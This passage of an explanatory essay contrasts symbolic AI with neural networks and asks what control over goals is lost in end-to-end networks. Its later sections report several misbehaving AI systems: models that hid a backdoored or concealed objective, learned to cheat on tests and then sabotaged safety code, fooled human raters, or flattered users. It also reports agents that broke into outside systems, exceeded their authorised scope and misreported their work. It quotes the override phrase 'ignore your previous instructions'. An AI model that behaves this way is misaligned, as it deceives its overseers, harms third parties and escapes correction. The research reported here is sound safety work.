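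Cardon and colleagues tried to measure the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of scientific publications. They found 65,522 symbolic publications with terms such as "expert system", "Lisp" and "theorem prover", and 106,278 neural-network publications with terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "artificial neural network". They then compared how often other publications cited each group between 1935 and 2005, adjusting for the growth of science as a whole.

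Neural networks led in the early years, symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks led again from the mid-1990s. A separate map of the hundred authors most cited in AI papers also showed two camps, with Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon in one and Hinton, Rumelhart and Yann LeCun in the other.

The long period of symbolic dominance is probably real, since it matches the histories. But the search terms left out Bayesian networks, the statistical models that IBM used, and support vector machines, a popular learning method of the 1990s. Because the comparison covers only two groups, it can't show that a third approach was doing well between them.

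One of the three French researchers whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed said that until 2010 it was practically impossible to publish a paper on neural networks, yet the study's chart shows neural networks ahead of symbolic AI in citations from the mid-1990s. Both could be true, because the database covers all of science, including engineers and other scientists who used small networks as a tool, while the interviewee was talking about computer vision. The ratio would also rise if citations of symbolic work fell faster than citations of neural networks.

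If his account is right, neural networks succeeded with little institutional help. From 1995 to 2007, Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio led a small group whose only dedicated support came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Money and prestige explain why so few people worked on neural networks in those years, but they don't explain why the networks succeeded.

### The hardware lottery

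Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors carry out instructions mostly one after another, which suits written rules. Neural networks need enormous numbers of multiplications that a machine can do at the same time. Graphics processors, developed for video games, happened to be good at this.

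In one of Hooker's examples, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later, researchers at Stanford could train a network of the same size on three computers with graphics processors. Cardon and colleagues also report that in 2009 graphics cards made training up to 70 times faster.

If Hooker is right, an old idea should succeed soon after suitable hardware arrives, without much change to the idea. AlexNet fits this prediction well. According to one interviewee, someone asked LeCun after AlexNet's 2012 victory whether such models were really different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he replied that they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, because AlexNet used newer techniques that made deep networks easier to train. It also needed far more labelled data, which better chips could not have supplied. LeCun's early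 work on postcodes had used 9,298 images of digits, while AlexNet used ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs.

It is harder to say whether suitable hardware could have arrived earlier. A reader commenting on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that parallel chips for neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon in the early decades. This is plausible, but the reader gives no cost estimate. If the claim is right, Rosenblatt would have failed even with a larger grant.

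Hooker's explanation works less well for the decline of symbolic AI. Symbolic researchers had machines designed for their programs and later, as their field lost prestige, cheaper machines that ran the same programs just as fast.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), published his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in March 2019. He argued that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but that progress then stalls. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

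This may also explain why symbolic AI won first. When computers were slow, written knowledge should have had the advantage, and symbolic researchers at the time said it did. Minsky wrote in 1968, in a passage Olazaran quotes, that symbolic programs solved harder problems than neural networks because people had given them suitable methods and specific facts. He proposed setting learning aside until researchers better understood how to represent knowledge. Cyc fits the second half of Sutton's prediction, since people were still extending it by hand after almost forty years.

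However, Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that make good use of computation, and search was central to symbolic AI. Deep Blue is one of his main examples, though it used symbols, a hand-written evaluation and a separate search. His lesson therefore concerns the knowledge people write into a system, and has little bearing on whether the system should have separate modules. Stockfish's developers followed this lesson when they deleted their hand-written evaluation, but they kept the search separate.

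Rodney Brooks replied within a week in a blog post, "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere, since people had to design the networks and collect and label huge sets of examples. Image-recognition networks, for instance, use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Because engineers built this in, the network doesn't have to learn separately that a cat on the left looks like a cat on the right. Brooks also objected that chips were no longer improving as quickly, and that the cost and energy use of computation matter.

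In 2020 a Google team tested the Vision Transformer, which has much less knowledge about images built into its design than a convolutional network. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but as well or better when first trained on 300 million images. Built-in knowledge mattered less with more data, as Sutton would expect. But people still designed the new network, and the much larger collection of images supports Brooks's point about cost.

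Sutton has been reluctant to claim language models as evidence for his argument, although they look like the best evidence for it because they improved enormously as developers used more computation. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), he and David Silver argued that learning from human data was approaching its limits and that systems would increasingly have to learn from their own actions. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

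The contrast is less sharp than it was because developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, for example on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Sutton's prediction is also hard to test because he sets no date for "eventually". If a method that relies on human knowledge is still ahead after ten years, he can answer that not enough time has passed.

### Did anyone choose opacity?

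Early neural network researchers deliberately spread a network's memory across many connections, because this resembled the brain and let the network keep working when some parts failed. Minsky and Papert were already objecting in 1969 to the "mystique" around machines whose information had no particular location. Supporters wanted robustness and learning, and the networks were hard to interpret as a side effect.

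In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman made the clearest argument for accepting models that are hard to interpret. He had helped develop decision trees, which people can read as a series of questions, and then random forests, which combine the answers of many trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F, but the forests predicted much better. Breiman accepted opacity only because he thought the goal was accurate information, and he argued that a simple model that predicts badly may give a misleading picture of the world.

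Sutton went a little further, writing that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He said they should build only the methods by which a system discovers things for itself. He was advising them to give up on writing readable contents into systems, but his reason was again that systems built that way stop improving.

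Some researchers resisted deep learning. In the interviewee's account of the 2012 meeting, the computer vision experts believed that they should be able to explain every step in their programs, and AlexNet's success dismayed them. Cardon and colleagues conclude that supporters of deep learning persuaded others to sacrifice intelligibility for a better grasp of complex data, so in their account people made this trade knowingly, at least by then.

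But the fiercest argument of the preceding years was about mathematical guarantees. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best one overall. Neural networks offer no such guarantee, and critics rejected papers on them for that reason. In 2007, after the main machine learning conference turned down their proposal, LeCun and his allies held their own meeting at a nearby hotel, where he argued that researchers should change the theory if networks worked better in practice. Neither side was defending a system that people could read. A support vector machine that recognises digits typically bases its answer on a weighted comparison with hundreds or thousands of stored examples, so choosing it over a neural network would have kept the guarantee but not the readable rules.

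## What control is lost when the goal is not a separate part?

The goal gave people more direct control over a symbolic system than any other readable part. Experimenters could make the robot Shakey push a different box by changing one character in its goal formula. A network trained end to end has no such formula. Engineers instead choose a training objective, which affects the network quite differently.

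STRIPS used its goal formula while planning, and without it would have had nothing to search for. In contrast, engineers can delete a training objective after training without changing the network's behavior, because running the network involves only its inputs and weights. The objective shaped those weights, but only through the situations that came up in training.

Training can't distinguish between two objectives that give the same score in every training situation. Suppose engineers reward a delivery robot for reaching the front door, and every house in training has a red front door and nothing else red. A reward for reaching red things would have produced the same scores and, from the same starting weights, the same network. At a house with a blue front door and a red garage, the robot's behaviour depends on which feature was easier to learn, not on which of the two objectives the engineers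 wrote.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. A neural network learned to play from the screen image, receiving 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The training levels varied in other ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study that used the same procedure, gives the scale of training as 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps.

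Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places the player could reach. The network still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network's skill carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal did not match the intended one.

The network's training method also produced an output, the critic, that looks like a place to store a goal. The critic estimated how much reward was still to come, and training used its estimates to improve the actor, the output that chose the moves. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable, and the player went straight through it all 114 times it reached it. The critic's estimate typically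 peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so someone who took the critic for the goal would have expected the player to stop there.

Since nobody had located a goal inside the network, Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. Their definition compares two explanations of a path τ. Either an agent was pursuing some reward R, or a device was following some fixed routine d:

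p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over possible routines

A network has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are more probable if it is pursuing a goal than if it is following a fixed routine. In a test in a small grid world, one player walked reliably to where the goal used to be, and its path was about eight million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the fixed routine. Another player got stuck when its starting point changed, and the fixed routine explained its behaviour better. CoinRun is too complicated for this calculation, so calling "move right" the network's goal is a judgement based on its behaviour.

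The failure became much rarer when 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to find it anywhere. But these remedies require someone to realise that the network might learn the coin's position instead of learning to pursue the coin itself. *CoinRun* reports a method that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the new levels without reward, although it still needed access to those levels.

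In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered, whereas a programmer writing a goal formula would have had to choose one.

A separate, explicit goal would not have guaranteed success in CoinRun either. A planner with the goal of reaching the coin needs a vision module to find it, and a module trained only on the original levels, where the coin is always at the end, might detect a coin wherever a level ends. However, engineers could see this error at the interface between the two modules and retrain the vision module without changing the planner. The training levels can cause the mistake in either design, but it is harder to find and correct in an end-to-end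 system, largely because the system lacks separate parts.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published an experiment in which a small change to a language model had effects far outside the subject of the change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

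The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes answered ordinary questions by praising dictators, giving dangerous advice or claiming that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, whereas the original model never did. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of up to 50 per cent with a newer model.

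According to the summary of the work in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The flawed code was therefore not by itself enough to cause the effect. The training seems to have changed something more general, such as how willing the model was to harm the person it was helping. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the change as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

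The effect can also stay hidden. When Betley and colleagues included insecure code only in training examples that contained a trigger phrase, the model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present. Someone who tested the model without knowing the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

Betley and colleagues had chosen their examples deliberately, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect from a problem that arises in ordinary training. Its researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test program report success. The model then behaved badly in other ways, and in one evaluation it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction during training that said cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but its other bad behaviour was greatly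 reduced.

Changes to symbolic systems did not always stay local either, as XCON's programmers discovered. XCON's rules affected each other by matching the same data, so a programmer could find out which rules were involved by reading their conditions. But nobody could have predicted from GPT-4o's weights that training it on flawed code would change its answers about dictators.

This control is lost mainly because the system has no separate parts. If a company used one network for writing code and another for conversation, training the first on insecure code could not change the second. But the company would lose the benefits of sharing weights. The effects of good training can also spread from one area to others, and researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to undo the misalignment.

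### Changing one fact

A programmer could delete one formula from Shakey's world model without changing the others, but to change a fact in a language model, engineers have to adjust weights that also affect other facts.

One well-known method, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022, can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It treats the weights of one layer as a table W. The table turns a list of numbers that identifies a subject, the key k, into numbers about that subject, Wk. To replace these with a new value v, the simplest form of the edit is

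new W = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

For the Eiffel Tower's key, the new table gives exactly v. For a different subject with key q, the output shifts by the same correction multiplied by kᵀq / kᵀk, which measures how much the two keys overlap. If the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6, so 60 per cent of the correction also applies to the Louvre. A subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected. The full method protects common keys better, but a layer with a few thousand dimensions can't give a far larger number of subjects keys that don't overlap.

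Researchers call such side effects ripple effects. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict them by measuring how strongly a model's internal representations of 11,427 facts overlap. Across several models and editing methods, its predictions correlated with the observed effects an average of 62.2 per cent better than an earlier measure's did. The paper also reports that an edit can affect facts far from the intended subject.

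Removing a whole subject from a model has side effects too. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied eight methods of "unlearning", which developers use to remove dangerous knowledge such as how to make biological weapons. They generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia, at increasing distances from the removed subjects. All eight methods lowered the model's accuracy on subjects it was supposed to keep. The damage was greatest near the target and shrank with distance, so removing virology might also harm the model's knowledge of allergies. The pattern was nearly the same in four models, which suggests that it depends mostly on the method, so better methods may reduce the damage.

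An edit can also fail to update other facts that depend on it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still tell a visitor to buy a ticket to Paris. In 2024 Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced a benchmark that tests for both unwanted side effects and missing consequences. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes the logical consequences of an edit as the hardest part.

Symbolic systems also have a version of this problem. If a program derives "the visitor needs a ticket to Italy" from the tower's location whenever someone asks, changing the location corrects the answer. But if the program stored the old conclusion separately, that conclusion stays wrong until something removes it, as when Shakey's PUSH operator left a door listed as blocked. A programmer could, however, search the list for stale conclusions.

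Cohen and colleagues got their best results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. People now give language models most of their goals the same way.

### Instructions, written principles and feedback

A modern language model usually receives instructions from two sources. The developer of an application writes a system prompt, which comes before the conversation, and the user types a request. These instructions resemble Shakey's goal formula in some respects, because anyone can read them and changes to them take effect immediately.

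Instructions for long tasks can include limits as well as goals. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's advice for a model released in November 2026. The company recommends that developers state the outcome the model must achieve and which decisions need the user's input. Its suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

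In Shakey, STRIPS could not include BLOCK in a plan unless every precondition held in its model of the world, and separate code checked this. When a language model is told to check before destructive actions, the network doing the task also has to recognise which actions are destructive. The instruction makes the model more likely to check, often much more likely, but nothing in the network guarantees that it will. Other text can also interfere. If the model reads a web page containing the sentence "ignore your previous instructions", it receives that sentence through the same input as the user's request, and developers have to train it to treat the two differently.

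Developers use written principles to shape behaviour that no single prompt covers. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it according to a written principle, and revises it. The researchers then train the model on the revised answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers use these comparisons for reinforcement learning. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its model Claude, explaining the reasons for many of the principles. OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's.

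These documents give outsiders something to criticise and a standard for judging whether an answer was a mistake. However, a constitution used in training is closer to a training objective than to an explicit goal. If Anthropic deleted a sentence from the published document, a model it had already trained would not change. If it then trained the model on the new version, it would have to test whether the intended behaviour had changed and whether anything else had.

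Feedback is useful for goals that people recognise more easily than they can describe. Typically, people compare two answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to assign each answer a score r that predicts their choice:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 73 per cent. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that would have been hard to define in a formula.

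But raters can only judge what they can see. In the same line of work, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The hand scored well on a wrong objective, whereas in CoinRun the objective was correct but the network scored badly in new levels. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, which it partly blamed on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Feedback also doesn't guarantee how a system will behave in situations unlike those that people rated.

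### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication.

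The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a difficult task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Part of this trade-off would exist in any design, since an assistant that often stops to ask permission will finish fewer tasks by itself. But in Shakey, a programmer could have let PLANEX retry a failed step more often without weakening any operator's preconditions. OpenAI had no separate setting for either quality. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company planned to investigate what had caused the regression.

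Tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, show how hard it is to measure whether a model stays within its limits. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

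Britain's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking in a different test. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack could, for instance, involve slipping malicious code into a project that others rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. In some cases, it wrote in its reasoning that an action was outside the limits, then justified the action as harmless or not expressly forbidden.

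The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The results therefore don't measure how often the public version would do such things, but they show that a model that scores zero on one test of scope may still exceed its scope elsewhere. The findings also concern a different model from the one OpenAI held back.

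OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's system card (its safety report), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, so honest reporting was still a weakness, as it had been in GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

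OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and decided not to release it, but this control applied to the model as a whole. The company could not keep the model's greater persistence and replace only the part responsible for respecting limits.

### The limits of a written goal

Defenders of language models can reply that an explicit goal gives people control only if they state it correctly and its terms match the world. Suppose Shakey's experimenters had wanted to keep visitors out of the clock room. The goal BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2) would have been easy to read, and the robot might have achieved it perfectly, but it covered only one of the room's four doors. The experimenters could have added the other three, but the formulas had no term for a visitor, so they couldn't have stated what they wanted. EURISKO's explicit "worth" scores failed for a related reason when one heuristic raised its own score by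 claiming credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

Control depends on more than whether people can read the goal, because an explicit goal can even make a machine harder to correct if the machine treats it as certain. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues showed this in 2017 with a simple model called the off-switch game. Suppose a robot calculates that an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot first lets her decide, and she switches it off whenever the action would be harmful, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the decision to her because it is uncertain about what she wants. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing from letting her intervene. This result depends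 on her judging the action correctly.

Language models can also follow instructions that no symbolic planner could have used. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests telling the model to "preserve the author's content and wording" when it edits a text, and to give outside readers the background they need. To do this with STRIPS, someone would first have had to write operators for editing sentences and define in formulas what counts as an author's content. Even after decades of work on Cyc, nobody had definitions that would make this practical.

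This flexibility leaves people with more checking to do afterwards. STRIPS could test whether its goal was true in its model by looking for a formula. To check whether a language model has preserved an author's content, someone has to compare the original with the model's version, or ask another model to compare them and decide how far to trust its answer.

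## Can the goals, models and plans inside a network be found?

OpenAI had not built a separate part of GPT-6.1 Astra for staying within limits, but training might have produced one anyway. A network without a labelled goal, world model or plan may still contain numbers that function as one. Finding them is one aim of mechanistic interpretability, which is research into how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

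### Reading a number and changing it

As a network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its activation. To find out whether the activations contain some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small separate program, to predict that information from the activations alone. For a driving network, they could record the activations for thousands of images, train a probe to tell which images include a pedestrian, and test it on images not used in training.

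An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose a driving network has an internal number that is 1 only when a pedestrian is ahead. If the later layers multiply that number by zero, a probe can still read it perfectly, but it has no effect on how the car drives.

Researchers test whether a network's output depends on an activation by intervening: they change the activation, let the rest of the network run, and see whether the output changes. Changing the pedestrian number from 0 to 1 has no effect on the brakes, but changing the other number does.

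### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which a list of past moves doesn't directly show.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of tile names, and the network learned to predict the next one without being given a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because the network also did well on games it had never encountered. When the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with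 a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. In the seventh of the eight layers, the best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong 26.2 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so the low error rate came from the network's training and not just from the probe.

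To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed one tile in it. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent, the method that normally adjusts weights:

new activation = old activation − step size × slope of the probe's error

Here "error" means the difference between the probe's reading and the altered board. In one example, the next layer restored the tile's original colour after a single edit, so the researchers repeated the edit in several successive layers.

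If the network used the board, its predictions should have changed to the moves legal on the altered board. In 1,000 test positions, the predictions from before the intervention averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board, and those from after it averaged 0.12. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is particularly good evidence because the network couldn't have learned those positions from its training games.

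These probes were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found one. The network represented each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. This is a form of the "exclusive or" problem, which a simple perceptron cannot solve, so a linear probe for black discs was bound to fail. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked, and adding a vector to the activations was enough to control the network's moves.

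In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models and found similar board features in all of them, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

It is easier to look for a world model in a network trained on Othello because researchers already know what a correct one contains. Real environments are messier, and a network can predict well without having a correct model of them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi rides in New York. Its directions were almost always valid, but the street map they implied included streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed about 1 per cent of the streets, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 67 per cent.

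### Plans for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Like STRIPS planning, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. Researchers have studied one Sokoban-playing network, called DRC, because it behaves as if it plans. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), showing DRC the first image of a level ten times before it moves, which gives it more time to compute, improves its solve rate by 4.7 per cent.

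In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues used probes to look for the network's plan. For every square, a probe can predict which way the network will later push a box from there. These predictions, drawn as arrows on the level, form a route for each box, often before the network has made the moves.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), researchers adapted their probes from this work, then altered the network's activations so that the probe predicted different directions for the boxes. The boxes' later movements also changed. Of everything the researchers probed for, box direction had the strongest effect on the network's behavior. They call this strong evidence that the network represents a plan and uses it.

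They found much less evidence of search. In one level, the arrows first sent a box down and right, and the network later replaced that route with another. But they found no sign that the network held two complete plans at once, or that it had a mechanism for comparing them and picking the better one. Bush and colleagues had suggested that the network builds routes from both ends, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. *Path Channels* traced part of the mechanism. Many of the network's channels, which are grids of activations laid out like the level, directly represent how strongly the network tends to move in one direction, either soon or later.

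STRIPS finished its plan, a list of actions that anyone could read, and passed it to PLANEX before the robot moved. The Sokoban network instead keeps revising its arrows as it plays, and people need probes to read them.

### Moving the cheese

The team that trained the CoinRun network also trained another to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

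Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first asked whether the network's choices followed a pattern. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Three distance measurements predicted the network's choice 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to head for cheese that was nearby, so neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" describes its goal.

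About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. They tested the 11 by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

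They then set one activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a place with no cheese. The network often went there and ignored the real cheese, but some places were hard to send it to, particularly those far from its usual route to the corner. On a measure of how likely the network was to take the direct path to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 in small mazes and editing all eleven scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

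Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the experiment looks more like a change to the network's world model than to its goal. Changing Shakey's goal would have meant typing a different formula. Changing AT(BOX2,...) in its world model would also have redirected the robot, but by sending it to the wrong place to find the same box. The edit to the maze network resembles the change to Shakey's world model. It moved the cheese in the network's internal picture of the maze and left the tendency to approach cheese unchanged, wherever that is in the weights.

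### Looking for an objective that someone has hidden

A language model's goals may have no identifiable location in the network, and the model may have been trained not to reveal them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a model a hidden objective of this kind and challenged other researchers to find it.

Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, even where users would not want the result. They first trained it on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, and it began to exploit the rest as well. Finally, they trained it not to admit any of this when asked.

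Four teams had three days to investigate the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it. Some auditors used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. An auditor can look up which texts activate a suspicious feature to find out what it responds to.

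The result is encouraging, but the training data included documents that described the flaws, so the teams could find much of the answer by searching the data, without understanding the network. If a goal emerged by accident, the training data might contain no such documents. The teams described what the model tended to do, but an engineer would still have had to retrain the model to remove the tendency.

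### Giving the search a new target

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed going further in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He suggested that with good enough tools, engineers could find the part of a network that searches for plans and connect it to a goal of their choice. There are three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends".
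2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to achieve a goal.
3. Rewire that process so that its goal is the chosen concept.

This would recreate the arrangement in Shakey, where STRIPS accepted any goal formula. It would also prevent the CoinRun failure, because engineers would set the goal directly. They would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

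The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of the target, and that training produces a general-purpose search that can work towards many goals. Either assumption could be false. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a network might have concepts for the things people care about, but these concepts could be very fuzzy.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the assumption about search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it needs shortcuts to generate a few good ones. If it considers only ten plans, most of the planning happens in generating those ten. Changing the test that picks between them might have little effect, because the network generated all ten for the old goal.

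Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Suppose someone wanted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, instead of winning. Stockfish's search could work with the new goal, but its evaluation of positions and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

Wentworth replied that a program can generate its own shortcuts for a new goal. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to any destination as a guide. FF did much the same when it ignored delete lists. He also pointed out that people retarget one another all the time, as when a colleague of his was asked to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, draw up a guest list and ship books abroad before Christmas. Shah eventually agreed that a network could be built the way Wentworth described, but he still expected real ones to be more specialised.

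The Sokoban network gives some support to Shah. It has a plan that people can change, but no known part that takes a goal and searches for ways to reach it. But it was trained on only one kind of task, which put little pressure on it to develop a more general search. A language model that can follow thousands of different instructions is a better place to look for one, but much harder to analyze.

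### Do networks divide into modules?

Engineers could find and replace such parts more easily if trained networks divided into modules. One way to check is to look at the connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, divided networks into groups of units and measured how much of each group's connection strength led outside it:

n-cut = sum over all groups of (strength of connections leaving the group ÷ total strength of connections attached to it)

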